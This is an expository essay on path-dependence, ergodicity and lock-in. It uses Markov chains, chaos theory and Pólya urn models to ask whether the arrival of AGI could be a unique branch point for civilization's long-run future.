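# Path-dependence and the long-run future: is the arrival of advanced AI a unique branch point for civilization?

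## What it would mean for history to have a branch point

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. A small example is which side of the road a country drives on. The larger question is whether the whole course of civilization is path-dependent, with a few wars, inventions or decisions setting the direction of everything after them, or whether deeper trends would have led to much the same place regardless. Researchers who study the very long-run future have taken up this question because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Some of them argue that AGI would let people fix goals and institutions in place for millions of years. If they are right, the period around its arrival could be a branch point, after which many futures that are now possible would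 be ruled out.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1974), in *The Time-Travel Story and Related Matters of SF Structuring*, read time-travel stories as arguments about whether history has branch points. In one of his examples, by the poet Antoni Słonimski, people tamper with past events that had sad consequences, but other wars and disasters replace the original ones and history does not improve. Lem borrowed a term from physics and called such a history "ergodic". His opposite case is Ray Bradbury's "A Sound of Thunder" (1952), in which a tourist on a dinosaur hunt treads on a butterfly and returns to a present where English is spelled differently and a kind of dictator has won the presidential election. Lem objected that the hunters shoot tyrannosaurs without changing anything, though a falling tyrannosaur must crush far more flowers than a foot does. The objection also applies to real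 history, since anyone who calls one moment decisive needs to explain why the bigger event next to it was not.

Lem thought both views could be true. History as a whole may respond little to local disturbances and still contain a few "hypersensitive points" where a disturbance has much larger effects. His example from private life is a driver overtaking a truck as another car approaches. During those few seconds, a slight turn of the wheel may decide whether he reaches his destination, though for most of the journey it would make no difference.

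The two views fit together less well than they seem to. Strictly, a process is not ergodic if a disturbance at even one point can permanently change its outcome. Both views hold only if the effects at the sensitive points are large but eventually fade, or if "ergodic" just means that most disturbances fade. The effects of a fatal crash do not fade, so it matters which of these Lem had in mind and, more generally, what "ergodic" means.

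### Three uses of "ergodic"

In physics, a system is ergodic if the average of a quantity along one long history equals its average over all the states the system could be in. Ludwig Boltzmann introduced the term in 1884 to describe a closed system such as a box of gas, and called it a trick for simplifying the mathematics (Kirstein 2015, *From the Ergodic Hypothesis in Physics to the Ergodic Axiom in Economics*). If many people each throw a die once, or one person throws it many times, the share of sixes tends to one in six. Kirstein also describes a non-ergodic process, which draws 0 or 1 at random at the first step and repeats that number forever. The average over all possible histories is one half, but the average along any single history is either 0 or 1.

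Probability theorists often use "ergodic" in a stronger sense, to mean that a system's starting state eventually stops affecting it. The short note *Path-Dependent vs. Ergodic Systems* illustrates this with a metal arm on a pin. If the arm hangs vertically, it ends up in the same position wherever it began. If it lies on a flat surface, it stays where someone put it. The two senses usually agree, but they differ for a lamp that switches on and off every second. The lamp is lit half the time however it started, so it is ergodic in the physicist's sense. It is not ergodic in the stronger sense, because anyone who knows how it started can work out whether it is lit a million seconds later.

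A process can stop depending on its starting point without coming to rest. Each throw of a die is independent of the last, and the results never settle on one number, but the probability of each face stays the same. Słonimski's history is more like the die than the hanging arm, because the wars differ each time but there are no fewer of them.

Some economists use "ergodic" in a third sense, to mean that the rules of the system stay fixed. The economic historian Douglass North (1999), in *Dealing with a Non-Ergodic World*, called a world ergodic if it has "a stable underlying structure", so that a theory that works once will go on working. He thought that most of the questions economists care about don't meet this condition, because the world keeps producing novelty. Paul Davidson, an economist in the tradition of Keynes, put a similar idea in statistical terms in *A Response to John Kay's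 Essay on the State of Economics*, on the Institute for New Economic Thinking's website. He argued that in a non-ergodic economy, past data give no reliable estimate of future probabilities. *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?* (Olesen 2016) reviews other economists' criticisms of this usage. Rod O'Donnell accused Davidson of using two conflicting definitions, and Álvarez and Ehnts pointed out that a chaotic system can be ergodic and still be unpredictable.

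Whether a process follows fixed rules is a separate question from whether its starting state keeps affecting it. Kirstein's process of zeros or ones has rules that never change, and the effect of its first draw is permanent. A pond in a drifting climate is under changing conditions, but within weeks its temperature no longer depends on how warm it was when first filled.

From here on, "ergodic" has the second sense. A process is ergodic if its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started or on what happened along the way, and non-ergodic if it does.

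Álvarez and Ehnts objected that only mathematical systems can be ergodic or non-ergodic, and that a real economy is not one. History is not one either. Nobody can rerun it from other starting points, and Olesen reports the argument, from the same debate, that an observer might need infinite time to find out whether a system is ergodic. So "history is ergodic" is best read as shorthand for the claim that a model in which the effects of the starting point fade describes some feature of history well over some period. Whether the claim holds depends on the feature and the period. Past hat styles may stop influencing new ones within decades, while the map of world religions keeps the marks of its past for a thousand years or more.

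### Path-dependence, lock-in and branch points

The economic historian Paul David, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, tied path-dependence to non-ergodic random processes, whose long-run probabilities depend on the history of the process. Ordinary usage also includes effects that fade. A failed harvest may decide next year's election but leave no trace a thousand years later. Sceptics about influencing the far future hold that nearly all effects fade, or "wash out", leaving the long-run future as it would have been anyway.

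The philosopher William MacAskill replied to the sceptics in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The sceptics deny that history has persistently path-dependent effects. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have occurred, will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilization, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

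Lock-in is harder to define. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined it as key aspects of civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. MacAskill objects that defining lock-in by impossibility leaves out rulers who could change their minds but never will, which he regards as a central case. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman point out in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that it is also unclear for whom a change is impossible when the beings in charge were built to dislike the change.

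A different approach would count any state that is very likely to last. But this would miss a society stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust, in which no single state lasts. It would also miss a moment that settles much of a society's future while its outward form keeps changing. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers want. Either regime might later change beyond recognition, and the expected value of the long-run future might still depend on which country became dominant.

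Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time, and a much smaller set of outcomes has any non-trivial probability afterward. Human extinction would be one example. Another would be many independent groups of space settlers leaving in different directions, if this made global coordination permanently infeasible.

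Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilizations, but who still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. Actual people's expectations would not work, because they can shift without anything being locked in, as they would if astronomers found tomorrow that an asteroid had been on course for Earth for a million years.

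The definition has drawbacks. It sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty, so there is no clear line between lock-in and large path-dependence. For this reason, MacAskill treats persistent path-dependence as the basic idea. The definition also groups a ruler who rashly fixes his first idea forever with a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Finally, a locked-in future may be excellent under this definition, which departs from an older usage in economics. David (2005), in *Path Dependence*, wrote of lock-in to inefficient outcomes, ones that people could improve for someone without making anyone else worse off, and he distinguished this from path-dependence itself.

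A branch point is a period in which a large share of the uncertainty about the long-run outcome is resolved. It is unique if no other period resolves a comparable share. Variance offers one way to make "share" exact. Let V be the value of the long-run future and H(t) everything that has happened up to time t. The share resolved between time s and a later time t is then

( E[Var(V | H(s))] − E[Var(V | H(t))] ) / Var(V)

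where Var(V | H(s)) is the variance that remains for the imaginary observer who knows history up to s, and E averages over the ways history might go.

A toy civilization that tosses one fair coin per century illustrates the formula. In the first case, each of a hundred coins permanently fixes one of a hundred equally important institutions as good or bad, and V is the number of good ones. Each century resolves one hundredth of the variance, so this history is path-dependent throughout but has no branch point. In the second case, only the fortieth coin has a permanent effect, and V depends on nothing else, so the fortieth century resolves all of the variance. In the third case, each coin affects only its own century, the future lasts many millions of centuries, and V is the average over all of them. V will almost certainly be close to one half, so there is almost no variance for any century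 to resolve.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This figure is his own judgement and doesn't come from a model. If it is about right, this century is a branch point, but not necessarily the only one, because two thirds of the variance would remain and some later century could resolve as much or more.

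### Four properties that come apart

Someone who says that an event changed the course of history may mean that the event could have gone otherwise, that its effect lasts, that people could have foreseen the effect, or that the effect matters. These are different properties, and writers on path-dependence often switch between them without saying so.

The QWERTY keyboard is David's best-known case. If he is right that typists ended up with this layout through historical accident, then it could have been different, and the accident's effect has lasted for about a century and a half. Hardly anyone in the 1870s had reason to foresee that the layout would outlive the typewriter. It is doubtful whether the layout matters. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David complains that sceptics keep demanding "oomph", proof that such accidents have large effects. The demand seems fair,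 since how long something lasts is weak evidence of its importance. The abstract of his *Path Dependence, Its Critics and the Quest for 'Historical Economics'* also separates tests for non-ergodicity from assessments of economic significance. Critics have seriously contested the facts of the keyboard story and of David's other cases, such as the victory of VHS over Beta, as Klein (2007) notes in *Paul David on Path Dependence*.

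In Bradbury's story, by contrast, killing a butterfly has a lasting and enormously important effect that nobody could have foreseen. Such an effect gives no one a reason to step on butterflies or to avoid them, because as far as anyone can tell, stepping on one is as likely to prevent a dictatorship as to cause it. MacAskill's third condition, that an effect must predictably change expected value, is meant to exclude such cases. The definition of a branch point allows them, because a period could resolve most of the uncertainty about the future without the people living through it knowing which of their actions were doing so.

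MacAskill suggests that the American founders could turn out to be a case with all four properties. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States then leads the way to superintelligence, and institutions that AGI enforces carry the same values forward, the founders will have steered the long-run future in a direction they would have liked. This possibility complicates the search for branch points, because the eighteenth-century decision would become permanent only through what happens in the twenty-first century. Much of the uncertainty may therefore resolve long after the cause that people would credit.

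### Five claims about the long-run future

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set out five views of what will happen to intelligent life over millions or trillions of years:

- **Extinction.** Humanity will almost certainly die out within the next million years.
- **Darwinian convergence.** Intelligent life will spread through the stars and evolve rapidly towards maximal reproductive fitness.
- **Moral convergence.** Reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some specific "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
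- **Permanent unpredictability.** At no time will it be predictable what intelligent beings will choose to do in the following thousand years.
- **Stability in many possible shapes.** It is possible to stabilize many features of society for millions or trillions of years, and in many different forms, so that civilization's long-term behaviour depends on what happens early on.

The first three imply that there is no branch point ahead, because the outcome is already settled and only the path and timing remain open. For extinction, this follows only if extinction is almost certain. If it is merely possible, a period that determines whether humanity survives would resolve much of the uncertainty about the long-run future. Permanent unpredictability also rules out a branch point, because the uncertainty about what people will choose never goes away, so no period can remove a large part of it.

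Only the fifth claim leaves room for a branch point, and it does not imply one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who defend it, argue mainly that AGI would make such stability feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would choose it. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but allow that one could reasonably argue for any of the first three endings as the probable one even if stability is possible. Perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution whose goal they could not later change, or perhaps most people would arrive at similar ideas of the good after enough thought. In either case, the future might depend rather little on early events, even though people would be able to fix it in many different forms.

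A branch point also requires the yearly chance of locking into a stable state to jump while several different outcomes are still possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will very probably end up in one. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, a civilization that has not yet locked in has roughly a 10 per cent chance of doing so over the next century, and a less than 1 per cent chance of avoiding it for five thousand years. Lock-in is then all but certain eventually, but no century stands out much from its neighbours. If the chance rose to 5 per cent a year, more than nine in ten civilizations would lock in within fifty years.

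## How a system forgets or keeps its starting point

A civilization with a 0.1 per cent chance of locking in each year can be modelled as a simple Markov chain, a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Here the two states are locked in and not locked in. The theory of Markov chains gives exact conditions under which the effect of the starting state fades, and a formula for how fast it fades.

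### States and transition probabilities

A Markov chain has a list of possible states, a starting state and a table of transition probabilities. For each state, the table gives the chance of moving to every other state in one step and the chance of staying put. These chances depend only on the system's current state, not on how it got there.

The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* uses the weather in the Land of Oz as an example. Oz never has two nice days in a row, and a nice day is equally likely to be followed by rain or snow. After a rainy day, the chances are 1/2 for rain, 1/4 for snow and 1/4 for a nice day. After a snowy day, the chances of rain and snow are swapped.

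Applying the table repeatedly gives forecasts further ahead. If today is nice, the chance of a nice day is zero tomorrow, 25 per cent the day after, then about 19 per cent, and very close to 20 per cent from then on. If today is rainy, the forecast approaches the same long-run distribution of 20 per cent nice, 40 per cent rain and 40 per cent snow. After a week or so, the weather on the first day makes practically no difference to the forecast.

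*Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) gives four conditions under which a chain with finitely many states loses all trace of its start. The transition probabilities must be constant. It must be possible to get from every state to every other, though not necessarily in one step. The chain must not cycle with a fixed period, and it won't if the system can always stay in its current state for a step. Finally, the transition probabilities must depend only on the present state, as in any Markov chain.

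Sober and Steel measure the trace by mutual information, which *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) explains as the number of bits that knowing one thing saves when specifying another. Under the four conditions, the mutual information between past and present falls exponentially towards zero.

### Modes and eigenvalues

In Oz, the chance of rain t days after a rainy day is

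0.4 + 0.5 × (1/4)^t + 0.1 × (−1/4)^t

The 0.4 is the long-run chance, and the other two terms are the remaining effect of the starting weather. The middle term comes from the contrast between rain and snow. A rainy start makes rain more likely than snow, and this advantage shrinks to a quarter each day. The last term comes from the contrast between nice and bad weather. It also shrinks to a quarter each day, but it changes sign each time, because a nice day makes the next day less likely to be nice and the day after that more likely. Each contrast is a mode, and the number that multiplies it at every step is its eigenvalue.

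The same kind of formula holds for every reversible chain, meaning one whose long-run behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards in time. According to *Introduction to Finite Markov Chains*, the chance that such a chain is in state y, t steps after starting in state x, is

π(y) × [ 1 + f₂(x) f₂(y) λ₂^t + f₃(x) f₃(y) λ₃^t + … ]

Here π(y) is the long-run probability of y. Each further term is a mode with eigenvalue λ. The factor f(x) is the mode's strength in the starting state, and f(y) is its effect on the chance of ending in y. In non-reversible chains, eigenvalues can be complex, and a mode may then oscillate as it shrinks.

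No eigenvalue of a Markov chain is larger than 1 in size. A mode fades if its eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, though with an eigenvalue of 0.99 it takes about 69 steps to lose half its strength. Every chain has one eigenvalue of 1 that belongs to the long-run distribution and carries no information about the start, so a difference in starting points can last for ever only if the chain has another eigenvalue of size 1. A second eigenvalue of 1 preserves the difference unchanged, while an eigenvalue of −1 reverses it at each step, as with the lamp that switches on and off every second.

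The slowest mode determines how long the starting point matters. The textbook defines the relaxation time as 1/(1 − |λ|), where λ is the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, excluding 1 itself. Over one relaxation time, a slow mode shrinks to about 37 per cent of its strength. The starting point's lost influence cannot recover on its own. *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (2015) shows that when any Markov process runs from two different starting distributions, the relative information between the two distributions, which measures how different they are, never increases.

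### A world with two states

Suppose that the world is always in one of two states, A or B, which might stand for the dominance of one or the other of two religions. In each century, a world in state A has a chance a of switching to B, and a world in state B has a chance b of switching to A. If p is the probability of A in one century, the probability in the next is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

This settles at b/(a + b). Subtracting that value from both sides shows that the distance from it is multiplied by 1 − a − b each century. The same calculation appears in the textbook for a frog that jumps between two lily pads.

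If a + b is no more than 1, the result can also be read as a lottery held each century. With probability a + b, a fresh draw from the long-run distribution replaces the present state, and otherwise nothing happens. This lottery gives the same transition probabilities, so the surviving trace of the start is the probability that no redraw has happened yet.

| Chance of switching per century, each way | Half-life of the trace | Trace left after 1,000 years | Trace left after 1 million years |
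|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 660 years | 35% | practically none |
| 0.1% | about 35,000 years | 98% | practically none |
| One in a million | about 35 million years | over 99.99% | 98% |
| Zero | unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The rates are invented, and estimating real ones from historical data is a separate problem. But the table shows how little we learn in practice from knowing that a world is ergodic. The first three worlds are ergodic, yet over any period historians study, the third is indistinguishable from the last. MacAskill's definition of persistent path-dependence, in his essay for Forethought, requires only that an effect last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's life. The third world easily meets this condition if civilization lasts a million years, but if it lasts a billion, only about two billionths of the trace remain at the end.

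Even a sizeable trace can be poor evidence about the past. Suppose both states were equally likely at the start and the switching rate is 5 per cent each way. Knowing the present state then gives 0.71 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about the state a century ago. It gives only 0.09 bits about the state a thousand years ago, although 35 per cent of the trace survives.

In the last row of the table, there are no links between the states, so the chain has a second eigenvalue of 1 and the starting point matters forever. A larger system without a fixed rhythm like the lamp's can remember its starting point permanently only if it has at least two separate groups of states, each of which it cannot leave after entering. The only thing such a system is certain to preserve is some information about which group it would end in. If each group has a single long-run distribution, all differences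 between starting points in the same group fade.

A single absorbing state doesn't make the long-run outcome depend on the starting point. If human extinction has some fixed chance of happening each century, every starting point eventually leads to it. That process is ergodic in the sense used here, even though extinction is irreversible. It becomes non-ergodic if civilization can also become permanently safe, because the starting point can then influence which of the two happens first.

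Sober and Steel give a biological example with two absorbing states. A population of fixed size contains two versions of a trait, A and B. At each step, one random individual copies itself and one dies. Without mutation, everyone eventually has the same version, and this never changes. The chance that it is A equals A's share at the start. If everyone has A today, this favours by 20 to 1 the hypothesis that everyone had A at the start over the hypothesis that 5 per cent did, however long ago the start was. If mutation occurs in both directions, however rarely, the population can always leave either state, and the evidence about its starting point eventually fades to nothing.

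### Falling rates and increasing non-ergodicity

Strictly, ergodicity has no degrees, because a process either loses the trace of its starting point or does not. People sometimes say that history is becoming "less ergodic", and we can use the two-state world to make that idea exact.

Let the switching rates change over time, and let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the values of a + b in successive centuries. After n centuries, the surviving trace is

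(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

As long as every r is below 1, this product stays above some positive number forever if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite, and shrinks to zero if the sum is infinite. In the lottery, the sum is the expected number of redraws over the whole future. If it is infinite, a redraw is certain to happen eventually.

The trace can fade away entirely even if the rates tend to zero. If a + b starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, the sum is 20 per cent and about 81 per cent of the trace survives for ever. If a + b is instead 10 per cent divided by the number of the century, the sum grows without limit and the trace tends to zero, but very slowly. It takes about 53,000 years to halve and another 54 million to halve again, and about 24 per cent is left after 100 million years. Each further halving takes roughly a thousand times as long as all the time before it.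 For a civilization of any plausible length, the difference between these two cases might therefore matter less than it does in the mathematics.

One measure of non-ergodicity is the share of the present state's trace that will survive forever. In the world where rates halve, this share is 81 per cent at the start, 90 per cent a century later and 95 per cent a century after that. Later states therefore leave a larger permanent trace than earlier ones, and the world becomes increasingly non-ergodic. In the world where rates fall as 10 per cent over n, the share is always zero, but the share that survives the next million years would still rise over time.

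Falling rates can also create a branch point. Suppose that a and b were both 5 per cent for a very long time, and then their sum began to halve each century. Let V be 1 if the world ends up in state A and 0 if it ends up in B. A thousand years before the rates start to fall, history has resolved only about 8 per cent of the variance in V. It has resolved 66 per cent by the time they start to fall, and 99 per cent five centuries later. These fifteen centuries therefore resolve about nine tenths of the uncertainty, even if nothing dramatic happens in them. More than half is resolved before the rates start to fall, because the later stability preserves the state the world reaches in those centuries.

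Changing rules can have stranger effects in larger systems. In *Merging and stability for time inhomogeneous finite Markov chains*, Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga (2010) use "merging" to mean the loss of the starting state's influence when transition probabilities vary over time. They show that merging occurs if at each step i there is some state the system can enter from every state with a probability of at least εᵢ, and the εᵢ sum to infinity.

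The Decomposition-Separation Theorem, which goes back to a paper by Andrei Kolmogorov, covers every finite chain, whatever its rules. After finitely many steps, the system enters a group of states and stays in it, though the group's membership may change over time. The total probability of crossing between groups, added up over all time, is finite. The start leaves a permanent trace only if there are at least two such groups. This result generalizes the finite-sum condition.

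It would be natural to think that if each era's rules would erase the past when applied for long enough, a succession of such eras must erase it too. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga show that this is wrong. Their recipe alternates one set of rules with its time-reversal, and three states are enough to carry it out:

- **Summer rules.** From state 1 or 3, move to 1 or 2 with equal chances. From 2, move to 3.
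- **Winter rules.** From state 1 or 2, move to 1 or 3 with equal chances. From 3, move to 2.

Either set of rules, applied all the time, would lead to the same long-run distribution from every start, but alternating them preserves information about where the system started. If summer comes first, a system that starts in state 2 moves to 3 in summer and back to 2 in winter, forever. A system that starts in 1 or 3 is never in state 2 at the end of a winter.

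A system can lose all trace of its starting point without settling into a fixed distribution. This would happen if the values of a and b swapped every century. *Ergodic Theory of Inhomogeneous Quantum Processes* (2025) distinguishes these two conditions and reserves "ergodicity" for chains that do both. Only the loss of the starting point matters for path-dependence.

### Historical eigenmodes

Real societies have many features, which change at different speeds. Suppose a region has two possible language families and two possible ruling houses, which change independently. Each century, the language family has a 0.5 per cent chance of switching, in either direction, and the ruling house a 30 per cent chance. The language mode then has an eigenvalue of 0.99 and the ruling-house mode one of 0.4. After a thousand years, 90 per cent of the trace of the original language remains, but only about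 0.01 per cent of the trace of the original rulers. A third mode, for whether a particular language goes with a particular ruling house, fades slightly faster than the ruling-house mode.

One could call such patterns "historical eigenmodes" by analogy, though this isn't an established term. The idea is that the same history can preserve some kinds of information while erasing others. For example, a border may outlast every government that defended it, while who won a particular battle may make no difference a few centuries later.

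If the parts of a system change independently, the slowest one determines the relaxation time of the whole, after allowing for how often each part moves. Calling an entire civilization non-ergodic is therefore a weak claim, because one permanently frozen feature makes it true, even one as minor as which side of the road people drive on. It is more useful to ask how much of the future's value depends on the parts that change slowly or never.

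We have some reason to expect the slow modes to be unimportant. Sober and Steel quote Darwin's observation that adaptive traits are poor evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins because fins are good for swimming, so the similarity is weak evidence of a common ancestor. Useless or harmful similarities are much stronger evidence. Likewise, we can learn little about a society's origins from its use of the wheel, but perhaps a lot from its word for water. Features that make a practical difference often come under pressure because of it, and that pressure can erase traces of the past.

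But a pressure that favours the majority preserves more of the starting point than chance alone does, while one that favours the minority preserves almost none of it. Suppose two populations of ten, without mutation, start with six and four individuals that have trait A. If survival and reproduction are purely random, A takes over in 60 per cent of cases in the first population and 40 per cent in the second. If each trait's fitness is proportional to how common it is, Sober and Steel's formulas give 75 and 25 per cent. If rarity is an advantage instead, the formulas give 50.3 and 49.7 per cent. Important features of civilization could be slow to lose the influence of their starting point if people gain by doing what most others do.

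Copying also protects information. Sober and Steel point out that a hundred living descendants may together provide more evidence about a remote ancestor than fewer descendants provide about a more recent one. Languages branch too, which helps linguists reconstruct parts of an unwritten language from its many descendants. But evidence of an event can outlast the event's influence on what matters. For example, a chronicle may still show who won a battle long after the result stopped affecting how anyone lives.

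### Chaos and lasting influence

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state soon lead to completely different histories. This sensitivity does not prove that history is non-ergodic, because a small event might change every later event without having a lasting influence on what the long run is like.

The logistic map is a standard example. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). If two starting numbers differ by one part in a million, the gap between them roughly doubles with each step on average, so after about twenty steps the two sequences have no visible resemblance. Yet the long-run frequencies are the same for almost every starting number, with a third of the steps below 1/4, a third between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third above 3/4. One exception is a sequence that starts at exactly 3/4, which stays there.

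Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argues that chaos can be defined as mixing. A system is mixing if any set of starting points, however small its range, eventually spreads over all the possible states in proportion to their long-run frequencies. Knowing the distant past to only finite precision then makes almost no difference to the probabilities of present events. On this definition, every chaotic system is ergodic, and in the stronger sense of the word, in which the starting state stops mattering. The exact past still determines the exact present, because the rules are deterministic, but only someone with unlimited precision could use this to make predictions.

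The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the best-known chaotic system in 1963 while studying three simple equations related to the motion of air. *The Lorenz attractor is mixing* proves that this system has Werndl's defining property. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished weather, the complete state of the atmosphere at one moment, from climate, the statistics of many such states. A butterfly might therefore change the date of every future storm without changing the average number of storms per century.

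Lorenz allowed for more than one possible climate. Science of Doom's *Ghosts of Climates Past* (2013) quotes the abstract of a 1968 paper in which he called a system "transitive" if its governing laws and environmental conditions uniquely determine its statistics over infinite time, and "intransitive" if they do not. *Resonances in a Chaotic Attractor Crisis of the Lorenz Flow* (2017) explains that a chaotic system with two separate attractors is intransitive because its long-run averages generally depend on which attractor it approaches. Lorenz also described "almost intransitive" systems, which behave in one way for a very long time and then change to another. These have only one set of statistics over infinite time, but their averages over long finite periods can differ. They correspond to a Markov chain with an eigenvalue just below 1.

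Chaos is thus compatible with both kinds of history, and it can also combine with lock-in. If history is chaotic while the world can still reach several groups of states, and the links between those groups later disappear, a trivial event may determine which group the world ends up in forever. The loss of the links makes the outcome permanent. Chaos only makes its cause small and, in practice, impossible to foresee.

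### How far the analogy holds

Markov chains are linear because the probabilities at each step are weighted sums of the probabilities at the previous step. Doubling the difference between two starting distributions therefore doubles the difference at every later time. Models of actual quantities, such as population or wealth, are usually not linear. Near one equilibrium, the modes of such a model describe fairly well how small disturbances fade or, unlike in a Markov chain, grow. They can't show what happens after a large shock, or whether a society might move to a different equilibrium.

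The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. Someone who tracks only the ruling house in the imaginary region above would conclude that its past fades within a few centuries and miss the language mode. Grouping states together causes another problem. The textbook shows that a grouped chain keeps some of the original's eigenvalues, but only if the chance of moving between groups doesn't depend on where in a group the system is. Categories such as "democracy" and "autocracy" almost certainly fail this test, because a new democracy and an old one have different chances of collapse. A model with only these two states would seem to depend on the past in a way that a more detailed model might not.

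Heikkila (2010), in *An information perspective on path dependence*, treats this as a question of how fully existing organisations and norms contain the relevant information about the past. In his chess analogy, the pieces on the board almost fully describe the state of a game, but they don't show whether a king has moved and so lost the right to castle. Adding this fact restores the Markov property.

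For history, we may never finish adding information to the state. The working paper *Path-Explosive Behaviour in Economic Time Series* (Perles Ribes, 2026) gives the example of a new tourist region. Each decision about airports, zoning or advertising permanently alters how far the region can grow, so its prospects depend on the whole sequence of decisions and not just on last year's tourist numbers. Including the entire sequence in the state would make this a Markov chain. But no state could then recur, because the sequence only gets longer, so the theorem that guarantees one long-run distribution would no longer apply.

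A growing set of possibilities doesn't guarantee that information about the past survives, either. *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution* (2016) analyses systems whose complexity increases without limit. In its statistical model, each step passes on nearly all of the existing information, but information about any given past state eventually disappears completely, even with strong path-dependence. Information can survive if the system stores it as exact strings of symbols. So when the set of possible states isn't fixed, whether information about the past survives depends on how each step uses what came before, as in economists' urn models, where every draw changes the odds of the next.

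## How self-reinforcement makes early accidents permanent

The simplest urn model starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. George Pólya introduced the model to describe, among other things, the spread of infectious disease, according to Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007). It could also describe a market in which each new buyer asks a randomly chosen owner what they bought and buys the same thing.

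Each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total than the last, so the share of red balls moves less and less. The share settles in every run, but at a value that differs from run to run. Before the first draw, all final shares are equally likely, so red is as likely to end up with 0 to 10 per cent of the balls as with 45 to 55 per cent.

If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and red's expected final share rises from a half to two thirds. At every stage, red's expected final share equals its present share, because the next ball leaves the share unchanged on average. This makes it possible to calculate how quickly the draws settle the outcome. After n draws, red's share is equally likely to be any of n + 1 evenly spaced values between 1/(n + 2) and (n + 1)/(n + 2). The variance of these values is n/(12(n + 2)), while the variance of the final share, seen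 from the start, is 1/12. The draws so far have therefore resolved n/(n + 2) of the variance, and the expected remainder is

2/(n + 2)

of the original. The first draw resolves a third of the variance, the first two resolve half, and the first eighteen resolve 90 per cent. The thousand draws that follow the first thousand resolve only about a tenth of 1 per cent.

The branch point of this process is therefore at the very beginning. Early draws follow the same rules as later ones and matter more only because the urn contains so few balls at that stage. If civilization worked like this, its branch point would be far in the past, and it wouldn't have taken a special technology to create it.

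The urn also shows how hard it is to recognise path-dependence in a single history. The order of the draws doesn't affect the probability of a sequence, so red-red-blue and blue-red-red each have a probability of 1/12. As a result, Pemantle explains, the draws have exactly the same statistics as tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random between 0 and 1. But the coin's bias is fixed before the first toss, while the early draws from the urn create its long-run share of red. The same problem arises when one product wins a market, because its early sales may have caused the later ones or may just have shown that it was better. Rerunning the market would help, since a better product should win every time.

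Small changes to the rules can stop early accidents from having a permanent effect. In a version by Bernard Friedman, each draw adds some balls of the drawn colour and a smaller number of the other colour. The shares then always approach one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, but the approach can be very slow. With nine balls and one, an early lead in share halves each time the number of draws grows 32-fold. With 1,000 and one, the number of draws must grow by a factor of more than 10^150 to halve the lead, so the accident is permanent for any practical purpose.

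### How one option takes the whole market

In the 1980s, the economist Brian Arthur used urn models to explain why one technology beats another. Under Pólya's rule, a product's chance of making the next sale equals its current market share, and the market settles into a stable but random division. Arthur also considered markets in which a lead helps more than proportionally, so that the chance of the next sale depends on market share raised to a power greater than 1. Then one product eventually takes the whole market, and chance events near the start largely determine which one. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) notes that with a power below 1, the shares become equal in the long run, so early accidents have no lasting effect on them.

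Suppose the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After one red draw, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/5, and after two red draws it is 9/10. In about 54 per cent of runs, the first colour drawn is the only one ever drawn. An inferior option can also win this way. If buyers prefer red, giving it twice as much weight as blue for the same number of balls, blue is still the only colour drawn in about 10 per cent of runs, and it wins some of the others too.

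*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarises Arthur's work, which attributed increasing returns to learning, network effects and economies of scale. Makers and users improve a product as they gain experience with it. A telephone or a file format is more useful if other people have it too. Producing in large numbers lowers the cost of each unit. All three advantages come from having many users, whatever the product's other merits, so a better product that arrives late may never catch up.

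### The dispute over the keyboard

In Paul David's account, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the inventor Christopher Sholes and the Remington company developed the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, partly to stop the type bars of early machines from clashing. Typists then learned QWERTY because most employers had it, which gave employers more reason to buy it. Better machines soon removed the mechanical problem, but by then changing a machine's keys was easier than retraining typists, so rival manufacturers adopted QWERTY too. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

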